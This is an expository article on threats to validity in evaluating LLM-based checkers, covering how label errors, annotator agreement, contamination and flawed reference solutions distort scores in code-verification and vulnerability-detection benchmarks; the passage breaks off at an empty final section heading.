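# Threats to Validity When Evaluating LLM-Based Checkers

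## What an LLM-based checker is and what its test score depends on

An LLM-based checker is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, judges whether something is correct, safe or supported by evidence. A software team might give one a function and a written requirement, such as "return the list without duplicates, in its original order", and ask whether the function meets the requirement. A newsroom might ask one whether a court ruling supports a sentence in a draft. Spam filters did a similar job long before language models existed, but a general model can check almost any kind of text, not just spam, if someone describes the task in plain English.

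The description can be very short. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Llama-2, an early open model from Meta, the text of a software requirement and asked whether the requirement had a stated quality, allowing only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The model's answers agreed moderately with those of human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones.

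People who rely on a checker's verdicts want to know how often they are wrong, and they usually estimate this from the checker's score on a test. The score depends on the checker, but also on where the test items came from, who decided the right answers, how much those people agreed with one another, and which language model the checker ran on during the test.

### From verdicts to a score

A test starts with a benchmark, a collection of items that each carry a reference label, which is the answer the evaluators treat as true. Suppose a benchmark holds 1,000 functions, each with its requirement, and 200 are labelled faulty and 800 sound. The evaluators probably did not build it, since many use a third-party benchmark, which other people assembled, often for another purpose. The builders may have based the labels on a reference artefact, such as a model solution or a suite of automatic tests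 that they took to be correct.

The evaluators run the checker on every function without showing it the labels, record its verdicts, and count how verdicts and labels match. The counts fill a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

| | Label: faulty | Label: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's verdict: faulty | 160 (faults caught) | 80 (false alarms) |
| Checker's verdict: sound | 40 (misses) | 720 (sound functions passed) |

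A false alarm is a fault reported in a sound function, and a miss is a faulty function that the checker passes. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the labels, here 880 out of 1,000, or 0.88. Precision is the share of the checker's fault reports that are right. False alarms lower it, here to 160 / (160 + 80) = 0.67. Recall is the share of faulty functions that the checker catches. Misses lower it, here to 160 / (160 + 40) = 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With 160 faults caught, 80 false alarms and 40 misses, it is 2 × 160 / (2 × 160 + 80 + 40) = 0.73.

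Accuracy alone can make a checker look much better than it is. A program that passed all of these functions without reading them would score 0.80 and catch no errors. The same problem arises with real models. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had language models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with an accuracy of 0.84. But GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 0.81.

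Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the share of faulty items in the benchmark. The same checker, which catches 80% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound functions, sees its precision rise from 0.67 to 0.89 on a benchmark with 500 faulty and 500 sound functions. Its recall stays the same, but recall is independent of the share of faulty items only if the labels are perfect (Foody, 2023, *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*).

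### Four threats and the kinds of validity

A threat to validity is a specific reason why a study's result may not support its conclusion. Researchers in empirical software engineering sort these threats under a few standard headings, which *A Call for Critically Rethinking and Reforming Data Analysis* (2025) defines in the usual way. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. Internal validity is the extent to which a study's design correctly identifies cause and effect. External validity is the extent to which the people and artefacts in a study represent those outside it. Researchers commonly add reliability, the repeatability or consistency of a measurement, which *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards* (2018) treats as a precondition for validity.

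Four threats matter most for LLM-based checkers, and they affect different types of validity. A benchmark's provenance, meaning where its items and labels came from and how people processed them, mainly affects external validity, because a score on students' homework is weak evidence of how a checker will perform on a bank's payment code. Unchecked reference artefacts threaten construct validity, because if the reference solution has a bug, the score measures agreement with a buggy program. Baltes and colleagues note that HumanEval, a popular set of short Python problems, had bugs in its solutions, documentation and tests when it was first released.

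Annotator subjectivity weakens reliability because a different group of annotators would have produced different labels. It can also weaken construct validity if the annotators had different ideas of what they were labelling. Relying on one language model mainly threatens external validity, because the result may not hold for another model or a later version of the same one.

Which type of validity a threat falls under is partly a matter of taste. Baltes and colleagues put the leakage of test items into a model's training data under internal validity, whereas Sallou, Durieux and Panichella (2024), in *Breaking the Silence*, put it under construct and external validity. *Breaking the Silence*, a short paper written in late 2023, is an early statement of the threats that language models bring to software engineering research. The three threats it names are closed models whose makers can change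 them without notice, leakage, and results that nobody can reproduce. The paper is now dated, because its experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, which far stronger models have long since replaced, and larger groups have since drawn up community reporting guidelines. It does not list wrong reference labels as a threat, although theirs is the only effect on a score that simple algebra can describe.

### How wrong labels distort a score

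Let *a* be the checker's true accuracy, the share of items it judges correctly. Let *e* be the share of reference labels that are wrong. Assume for now that the two kinds of error are independent, so the checker is equally likely to err on mislabelled and correctly labelled items.

Verdict and label then match in two situations. Both may be right, which happens on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of the items. Or both may be wrong, on a share (1 − *a*)*e*. With only two possible answers, two wrong answers to the same item have to be the same answer, and so they count as agreement. The score that the evaluators see is the sum:

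measured agreement = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

A checker that is right 95% of the time, tested on a benchmark with 10% wrong labels, would score 0.86 if its errors are independent of the label errors. It matches a correct label on 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of the items and a wrong label on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. A perfect checker, with *a* = 1, would score 0.90, which is the highest score an independent checker could get on this benchmark.

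By the same formula, evaluators would count 140 disagreements between the checker and the labels on 1,000 items. In 95 of these the checker is right and the label is wrong, and in the other 45 the checker is wrong. Somebody who reads through a good checker's apparent errors may therefore spend most of the time looking at wrong labels. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, reported that labels from users or third-party adjudicators had higher error rates than the best spam filters, including filters that had learned from the same source of labels.

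The formula can be rearranged as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), which shows that label errors shrink the difference between any two checkers to 1 − 2*e* times its true size. With 10% wrong labels, true accuracies of 0.95 and 0.90 become scores of 0.86 and 0.82, a gap of four points instead of five. The more accurate checker still scores higher on average, but evaluators need more items to distinguish the smaller gap from chance. At *e* = 0.5, every checker scores 0.5 and the benchmark provides no information. Choi and colleagues use a more general version of the equation, in which the labeller may reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones at different rates.

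When faults are rare, label errors can lower a checker's measured recall much more than its measured accuracy. Foody simulated a classifier that is right on 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones, and scored it against labels with 10% independent errors. Applied to code, one of his settings corresponds to 1,000 functions, of which 100 are faulty. The label errors mark 10 faulty functions as sound and 90 sound ones as faulty, so half of the 180 functions labelled faulty are actually sound. The classifier flags 90 of those 180, which gives it a measured recall of 0.50 when its true recall is 0.80. Its measured accuracy falls only from 0.80 to 0.74.

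*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) distinguishes original accuracy, measured against the existing labels, from corrected accuracy, measured after the labels are repaired. In practice, people see only original accuracy. The paper's correction leaves out items whose true label remains unclear after human review. Such items may not fit *e*, which assumes that each item has one right answer.

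### When the score comes out too high

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose checker and label are both wrong on a share *j* of the items. They are then both right on a share *a* − *e* + *j*, and the measured agreement is

*a* − *e* + 2*j*

Setting *j* = (1 − *a*)*e* gives the earlier formula. The score is higher than the true accuracy whenever *j* is greater than *e*/2, meaning the checker repeats more than half of the benchmark's wrong labels. For example, if a checker has a true accuracy of 0.85 and 10% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, it scores 0.78 when its errors are independent of the label errors and 0.95 when it repeats every wrong label. In the second case, evaluators will think it errs on 5% of items when it errs on 15%.

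A very accurate checker can gain less from repeating wrong labels. With a true accuracy of 0.95, it makes too few mistakes to repeat more than half of them, so its score on the same benchmark cannot exceed 0.95. A poor checker can gain much more. In Foody's extreme example, a classifier is no better than a coin toss, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier is also wrong on every mislabeled item. The formula gives an agreement of 0.80.

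Since *j* cannot be negative or greater than *e*, the true accuracy lies within *e* of the score. If an evaluator knows only that the score is 0.86 and that a tenth of the labels are wrong, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives its own upper and lower bounds for the dependent case.

A checker and its labels share errors when both draw on the same faulty source. If a requirement is easy to misread, the person who wrote the reference solution and the LLM that checks other solutions may misread it in the same way. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* illustrates the same problem in medicine with a hypothetical blood test that detects 80% of cases and is compared with an older test that detects half. The comparison gives the correct 80% if the two tests err independently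 among the sick, but 96% if they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

The danger is greatest when the labels come from another language model, because language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

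Kim and colleagues then used one model as the judge, treating its answers as the truth and scoring the other models against them. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right if the judge had given it too. Models stronger than the judge got lower scores than they deserved, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. A benchmark labelled this way would distort the ranking of checkers as well as their individual scores.

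### What agreement between annotators can show

Benchmark builders often defend their labels by reporting that two people labelled the same items and mostly agreed. Raw agreement is hard to interpret, because two people who both answer "sound" nearly every time will agree often without looking at the code. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of items on which the two agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators, A and B, label 100 functions:

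| | B: faulty | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: sound | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 functions, so *p*ₒ = 0.85. By chance, both would say "faulty" on 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 of the functions and "sound" on 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so *p*ₑ = 0.71. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. This is "moderate" on a common scale, though the statisticians who proposed the scale in 1977 offered no evidence for its cut-offs.

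Kappa can be 0 despite high agreement if one rater gives every item the same label. If B had called all 100 functions sound and A had called 95 of them sound, they would agree on 95% of the items, but kappa would be 0. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) proves the corresponding result for when kappa is used to test whether two classifiers fail on the same items. If one classifier is perfect, kappa is 0 regardless of how the other performs.

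Kappa measures how much annotators agree, so it can be high even when their labels are wrong. If a labelling guide wrongly tells annotators to ignore crashes on empty input, two careful people who follow it will agree on every function, reach a kappa of 1, and mislabel every function that crashes on an empty list. Shared habits can also lead annotators to agree on wrong labels, even without a faulty guide. Baltes and colleagues cite evidence that crowdworkers flag fewer errors in text with an assertive tone. They also describe a study in which three language models agreed with one another more than human annotators did on some tasks, while agreement between models and humans was low on others.

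Adding more labellers does not solve the problem if they all share the same bias. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system was significantly better when the analysis ignored the shared errors, but not when it accounted for them. High agreement shows that a labelling procedure is repeatable, but finding out whether the labels are right requires checking a sample of them against evidence that the annotators did not share.

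### Contamination

A language model's training data may contain benchmark items or their answers, which is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the term to paraphrases, translations and discussions of the items. The paper lists four common routes. Developers collect the benchmark's own files when they gather text from the web, or they collect blog posts and teaching materials that work through the problems. They may also fine-tune a model on exercises that resemble the benchmark, and some deliberately add test items to the training data to raise the model's leaderboard rank.

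*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) grades contamination by how closely the training data matches the test items. The data may contain exact copies, paraphrases, or merely items from the same distribution, such as the other half of the same benchmark. The last grade is broad, since people normally build a good model by training it on material that resembles the eventual task. Removing exact copies addresses only the first grade. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks spread so quickly through repositories, forums and derived datasets that developers struggle to keep them out of later training runs, and even benchmarks with restricted access can get in indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a slower process that doesn't require a leak. When a whole field spends years improving its results on one benchmark, it keeps the methods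 that suit that benchmark.

Contamination usually raises a score, but it is hard to tell how much of a given score it explains. Sallou and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT-3.5 could describe in detail the bugs in Defects4J, a public collection of real faults in Java programs. They asked it to write tests for two of the methods, first in their original form and then disguised by deleting the documentation and changing the names. For one method, the original tests covered 71% of the code's branches, but the model never produced a test that compiled for the disguised version. For the other, the disguise did not significantly change coverage. Two methods are a very small sample, and the disguise did more than block recognition. The researchers renamed a function from "reciprocal" to "complementary", which could mislead even a model that had never seen the original.

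Contamination also interacts with wrong labels, because a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers has memorised the wrong ones too. This dependence pushes *j* up towards *e*, so the checker can score above the ceiling of 1 − *e*. If a tenth of the labels in a large benchmark are wrong and a checker scores 0.95, it must be repeating some of the errors, whether it learned them from the answer key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

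## Checking code against requirements: reference solutions assumed to be correct

Coding benchmarks usually come with a reference solution for each task, which makes one test of a checker easy to run. An evaluator shows the checker a requirement and its reference solution, asks whether the code meets the requirement, and counts every "no" as an error. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, ran this test on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all three rejected a large share of the solutions. These models are several generations old, so their rejection rates are weak evidence about current checkers, but newer evaluations still use the same benchmarks.

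The roughly 700 tasks came from three collections. HumanEval has 164 handwritten Python problems. MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) is a larger set written by crowd workers. QuixBugs is a small set of algorithms, each with a faulty and a corrected version, and this test used the corrected versions. The models saw the requirement and the code, but no test cases.

Jin and Chen tried three prompts. The direct prompt asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the three-step prompt asked for both and, if the answer was no, a repaired version of the code. The table gives the percentage of reference solutions that each model accepted.

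| Benchmark | Model | Direct | With explanation | Three-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 52.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.1 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | GPT-4o | 63.7 | 38.2 | 30.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.5 | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.9 | 66.1 | 55.3 |
| QuixBugs | GPT-4o | 62.5 | 50.0 | 30.0 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.5 | 75.0 | 72.5 |
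| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0 | 77.5 | 75.0 |

The paper says that accuracy fell consistently as the prompts grew. That is true of GPT-4o, but Claude accepted more MBPP solutions when it had to explain its answer, and Gemini did equally well on QuixBugs with the shortest and longest prompts. Jin and Chen attribute the decline to "over-correction", meaning that a request to explain and repair faults leads the model to assume the code has them.

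They also tried two prompts without the repair step. The more successful one had the model summarise the requirement, describe what the code does, and compare the two. With that prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the HumanEval solutions.

### Two weaknesses in the design

Jin and Chen showed the models only correct code, so they measured false alarms but not misses. A program that answered "yes" to everything would score 100% on this test. The rise to 85.4% may therefore mean that the new prompt helped GPT-4o tell good code from bad, or only that it made the model more lenient. The fall to 11.0% is also ambiguous, since a stricter reviewer might catch more bugs.

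The other weakness is that rejecting a reference solution is a false alarm only if that solution is correct. Two years earlier, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had shown that some HumanEval solutions are not. They wrote their own solution to each of the 164 problems, generated about 80 times as many tests as the benchmark had, and looked for inputs on which the two solutions disagreed. They found defects in 18 of the original solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were only slow.

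One of the ten is a function that checks whether a date is valid. To reject the 31st in April, June, September and November, it uses a condition of the form "the month is one of these four and the day is below 1 or the day is above 30". Python groups the "and" before the "or", so the function rejects the 31st of every month. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the error. If GPT-4o noticed it and answered "no", Jin and Chen would have counted a correct verdict as a false alarm.

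### How much the defects could change the result

The possible damage is easy to bound for HumanEval. GPT-4o's 52.4% corresponds to 86 acceptances and 78 rejections. If all 18 defective solutions were among the rejections, then it accepted 86 of the 146 sound solutions, or 59%. If it accepted all 18, then it accepted only 68 of the 146 sound ones, or 47%. The same calculation for the other results gives these ranges:

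| Model and prompt | Reported acceptance | If it rejected all 18 | If it accepted all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 86/164 = 52% | 86/146 = 59% | 68/146 = 47% |
| GPT-4o, three-step | 18/164 = 11% | 18/146 = 12% | 0/146 = 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, direct | 97/164 = 59% | 97/146 = 66% | 79/146 = 54% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct | 128/164 = 78% | 128/146 = 88% | 110/146 = 75% |

The main finding holds despite the defective reference solutions. Even in the case most favourable to GPT-4o, it wrongly rejected 41% of the sound solutions. That figure would fall below 10% only if at least 69 of the 164 solutions were defective, nearly four times the known number. The effect of the prompt also holds. GPT-4o accepted 68 fewer solutions with the three-step prompt, and at most 18 of those can be defective, so it accepted at least 50 fewer sound ones, a drop of at least 34 percentage points.

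Defects in the reference solutions distort the measured false-alarm rate more for a better checker. Claude rejected 36 HumanEval solutions with the direct prompt. If these included the 18 defective solutions, half of its apparent false alarms were correct rejections, and its false-alarm rate was 12% rather than 22%.

The bound does not cover unclear requirements. Liu and colleagues note that many task descriptions leave out which inputs are allowed, and they wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of the 164 problems. If a requirement does not mention empty lists and the solution crashes on one, a checker that flags the crash is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

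Unclear requirements are a bigger problem in MBPP, though the evidence there is more scattered. *MHPP* (2024), which introduced a harder benchmark, traced 18.82% of the model errors it examined on MBPP to the benchmark itself. Unclear descriptions accounted for 10.59%, and missing constraints or incorrect tests for 8.23%. These are shares of errors, not tasks, so they cannot be used in the same calculation. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a report on a family of coding models, reproduces one MBPP task whose tests would reject any correct solution.

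In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) list twelve MBPP tasks they consider ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. One of them asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returns the largest number, while the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. On 11% of MBPP tasks and 3% of HumanEval tasks, models kept producing the same wrong program. Some of these cases are probably plain mistakes by the models, but a model that always reads a task one way will tend to reject a reference solution based on another reading.

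Jin and Chen's set-up may have made the problem worse. Evaluators normally show a model a few tests with each MBPP description, which help clarify anything the description leaves ambiguous. Jin and Chen showed only the description and the code. Their MBPP rates are therefore weaker evidence of bad judgement than their HumanEval rates.

### The follow-up with faulty code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, repaired the first weakness by pairing each reference solution with a faulty version of the same function, which gave more than 1,400 items. They kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and added two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1 24B. A checker that always says yes would now miss every fault. The results on HumanEval, in per cent, were:

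| Model | False alarms, direct | Misses, direct | False alarms, three-step | Misses, three-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 2.4 | 73.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 5.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 2.4 | 36.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 17.1 | 84.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 6.7 | 48.8 | 4.9 |

(Jin and Chen count "correct" as the positive answer, so they call a false alarm a false negative and a miss a false positive.)

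The longer prompt made the models stricter but less accurate. GPT-4o's misses fell from 4 to 0, while its false alarms rose from 43 to 120. With equal numbers of sound and faulty functions, its accuracy dropped from 86% to 63%. The other four models lost between 3 and 8 points. On HumanEval, the 2025 conclusion that longer prompts reduce accuracy therefore holds for all five models, but the large decline occurs only with GPT-4o.

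Other results varied with the benchmark. With the direct prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 58.5% of the MBPP reference solutions, more than twice its rate on HumanEval, and Mistral missed 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs.

The two studies' results also differ for the same models. With the direct prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions in 2025 and 26.2% in 2026, and Gemini's rate fell from 40.9% to 25.6%. On MBPP and QuixBugs, neither model's rate changed by more than 2.5 points. A general change in the models would probably have affected all three benchmarks, so the HumanEval material is the likelier cause. The follow-up took it from a different package, HumanEval-X-Bugs, whose records allowed Jin and Chen to assemble complete functions. The models may have seen incomplete code in the first study, though neither paper reports this. GPT-4o's 21-point change is more than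 three times the 6.5 points that the 18 defective solutions could explain.

The follow-up also has a smaller discrepancy. Claude's false-alarm rate on HumanEval with the three-step prompt is 36.0% in the main results but 46.0% in a later experiment under the same condition, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The individual rates are less stable than reporting them to one decimal place implies.

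### What the follow-up leaves open

The second weakness remains. Jin and Chen acknowledge in their section on threats to validity that a reference solution may follow only one of several reasonable readings of a requirement, and that the benchmarks' tests may be incomplete. They do not measure how often these problems occur. Neither of their papers mentions the 18 known defects, although both cite Liu and colleagues on other points. If those defects are still in the new HumanEval files, then up to 18 of the 43 solutions that Claude rejected with the direct prompt were defective, and its false-alarm rate could be as low as 17%.

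The same assumption affects their analysis of why models reject good code. They sorted 4,190 explanations for rejections into categories, and the largest category (48%) was claims that the algorithm is wrong. They treat all of these claims as unfounded because the code is labeled "correct". An explanation that pointed out the misplaced "or" in the date function would have gone into this category.

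Pairing also introduced a new problem. The faulty functions mostly contain planted bugs, which may be easier to spot than the mistakes programmers and models make on their own. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had a GPT-5.6 model read both kinds eight times. It flagged 90 of 92 functions with planted bugs, but only 33 of 110 with bugs that another model had made while writing the code. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Dong kept only natural bugs in code that had passed a first set of tests. Even so, GPT-4o's miss rate would probably be higher than 2.4% on ordinary code.

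Jin and Chen list further limits. They used only one wording for each type of prompt, the companies behind the closed models can change them at any time, and short Python functions are unlike most of the code professional reviewers read. They do not discuss contamination, although *MHPP* found many MBPP problems on public websites. Contamination would probably work against their finding, since a model that remembers a reference solution should be more likely to accept it.

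They also propose a way to reduce false alarms. When a model rejects a function and offers a repair, a program runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. If the original passes and the repair behaves identically or fails, the program changes the verdict to "yes". With the three-step prompt, this cut the average false-alarm rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but misses rose slightly in most cases.

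The improvement is real, but it doesn't show whether models can judge code without tests, which was the study's original question. Reference solutions normally pass their own benchmark's tests, so those tests reveal much of the answer. The procedure could also have been used to audit the reference solutions and tests, but the paper reports only the overall rates. When a reference solution fails the extra tests and the model's repair passes them, either the solution or a test is wrong, and a person could find out which.

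### Results with newer models

Two later studies used newer models on the same benchmarks, though neither repeats Jin and Chen's design exactly. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, ran a pilot on 40 HumanEval and 60 MBPP problems, using the reference solution and a version with a planted fault for each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 voted on each function. The majority vote caught all the faults on HumanEval and 96.7% on MBPP, but it also rejected 5.0% of the HumanEval reference solutions and 41.7% of those from MBPP.

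A single rater reviewed the rejections and concluded that some were correct, because MBPP solutions contained faults that the tests had missed. Some of the disputed cases depend on mathematics that anyone can check, such as the area of a triangle inside a semicircle. Kadaboina cautions that the prompt may also have suited HumanEval better, since the problems used to choose the prompt overlapped with those in the main test. The results also depended on the model, with Haiku 4.5 alone rejecting 27.5% of the HumanEval solutions and 66.7% of the MBPP ones.

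The 5.0% rejection rate may be too low, even though it looks excellent. If 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are defective, a sample of 40 should contain about four defective ones, and the majority rejected two. The sample is too small to be sure, and some of the known defects concern only speed. Still, the best possible rejection rate on these solutions is probably above zero.

Dong had Claude Haiku 4.5 write new solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems rather than using the reference solutions as test items. Dong first removed two problems whose reference solutions failed their own tests, and used the much larger test suites begun by Liu and colleagues to determine which new solutions were correct. In a single reading, the GPT-5.6 checker flagged 10.7% of the faulty functions and roughly 4.5% of the correct ones, the latter inferred from Dong's other figures. Over eight readings, these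 shares rose to 30.0% and 16.0%.

These results show few false alarms and many misses, nearly the opposite of GPT-4o's behaviour. The faults were harder, and Dong counted a function as flagged only if the checker rated a problem serious enough to block the code. Instructions still had a large effect. Adding one sentence telling the checker to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised the eight-reading flag rates to 60.9% for faulty functions and 36.7% for correct ones.

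Another of Dong's results shows how misleading a test on correct code alone can be. Over eight readings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged only 5 of 150 correct functions, so Jin and Chen's original measure would have given it about 97%, far above anything in their 2025 table. But it also flagged only 4 of 110 faulty functions. It raised some objection, serious or not, to 59% of the faulty functions and 34% of the correct ones, but blocked few of them.

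Dong also examined whether flags on supposedly correct code were justified. In a new run, the GPT-5.6 checker flagged 20 of the 150 correct functions. Another model extracted the inputs that the checker had complained about, and Dong ran each flagged function and its reference solution on them. The outputs differed in two cases and matched in nine, and the other nine complaints yielded no usable input. Dong therefore found little sign of the hidden defects that Kadaboina found in MBPP. But this comparison would miss any fault that a function shared with its reference solution.

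The labels on the faulty functions are less certain. Checkers from three model families never flagged 57 of the 110. Two models reviewed these 57 cases, and both rated 44 of them as having a requirement that does not settle which output the tests should expect. No human checked their ratings. Eleven of the twelve MBPP tasks that Richter and Papadakis had criticised are among Dong's faulty functions. Many of the apparent misses may therefore come from gaps in the requirements, as some of the apparent false alarms do.

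Checking reference solutions before using them is feasible for benchmarks of this size. *CodeAssay* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, audited 138 of its tasks one by one and found seven reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests and five with security flaws. It dropped three tasks that were beyond repair and fixed the rest. HumanEval is only slightly larger, and Liu and colleagues published corrected solutions for all of it in 2023. Jin and Chen could have removed this threat from their HumanEval results by using those solutions.

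## Detecting vulnerable code: labels inherited from security patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit, such as a missing check that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. Testing a vulnerability checker requires thousands of functions already labeled as vulnerable or not. HumanEval has only 164 reference solutions, few enough for Liu and colleagues to rewrite by hand, but the usual vulnerability benchmarks hold hundreds of thousands of functions. Their builders took the labels from records of past security fixes.

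### From a vulnerability report to a label

DiverseVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, is a typical case. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) followed links from issues on two security-tracking websites to the relevant commits (saved sets of changes to a project's code). They tried to drop commits that had introduced a flaw rather than fixed one. For every function changed by a remaining commit, they labelled the version before the commit "vulnerable" and the version after it "non-vulnerable". They also labelled all the unchanged functions in the same files "non-vulnerable". The 7,514 commits produced 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions.

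BigVul, an older dataset, follows the same rule but starts from CVE records, entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It has about 189,000 functions, of which 10,900 are labelled vulnerable.

PrimeVul, from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), uses a stricter rule. It labels a changed function as vulnerable only if it was the only function the commit changed, or if the expert description in the vulnerability's public record pointed to it.

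Under the basic rule, each label relies on three assumptions: the report describes a real vulnerability, the linked commit fixes it, and every function the commit changed was part of the flaw. Nobody inspects the functions to check the last assumption.

### Where the chain breaks

One commit in Zstandard, Facebook's data-compression library, fixes a function that could write a byte past the end of its output buffer. The commit changes four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. But *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that only one of the changes affects what the program does, while the other three add debugging messages.

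Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, sorted the wrong labels they found by cause. In DiverseVul, 23 of 35 came from changes that the fix made necessary elsewhere in the code. For example, if a fix adds a buffer-size parameter to a function, the commit also has to change every function that calls it. Another 11 came from unrelated edits, such as new comments or deleted spaces. Only one came from a commit that was not a security fix.

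That last cause matters more in Devign, where it explains 27 of 50 wrong labels. Devign's builders searched commit messages for security-related words and then reviewed the commits by hand. In BigVul, 36% of the functions labelled vulnerable come from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that most of the Chromium reports it examined led to the wrong code, because the project's main home is not GitHub.

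The "non-vulnerable" labels are even weaker, because they mean only that nobody had fixed the function at that point. Croft and colleagues found identical code in BigVul with both labels, because the function was labeled non-vulnerable based on an earlier commit, before developers discovered the flaw.

Even when a label is correct, the item may not contain enough information to infer it. Most benchmarks of this kind give the checker a single function to classify as vulnerable or not. Risse and colleagues found 151 real vulnerabilities in their samples, and recognising each one required information from outside the function. For example, one function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero, but a checker that sees only this function can't tell whether the caller already rules that out.

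Detectors nonetheless score well on these benchmarks. To explain why, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word occurs in a function. It scored about as well as the leading detectors, even though word counts leave out the order of the words and therefore the program's logic. Something in the vocabulary, perhaps reflecting the habits of particular projects, correlates with the labels.

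Such learned patterns do not carry over to new data. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a small code model on BigVul. It scored 0.776 on held-out BigVul functions but 0.519 on a separate, manually checked test set.

### How reuse spreads the errors

Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024. BigVul and Devign each appear in 36 of them, and ReVeal, which also labels changed functions as vulnerable, appears in 22. In all, 53 papers used at least one of the three. Agreement between two of these papers is weak confirmation, because both may have scored their detectors against the same wrong labels.

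Newer datasets also inherit labels from older ones. VulnPatchPairs takes its functions from Devign, and Ding and colleagues judged only 36% of its "vulnerable" labels correct. Li and colleagues report that PrimeVul and DiverseVul share 69.8% of their samples. Combining datasets may also introduce contradictory labels. Zhang and Chen counted 25,807 distinct functions labelled vulnerable across BigVul, PrimeVul and DiverseVul, and 2,707 of them (10.5%) also appear in these datasets with the opposite label.

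### Audits by hand

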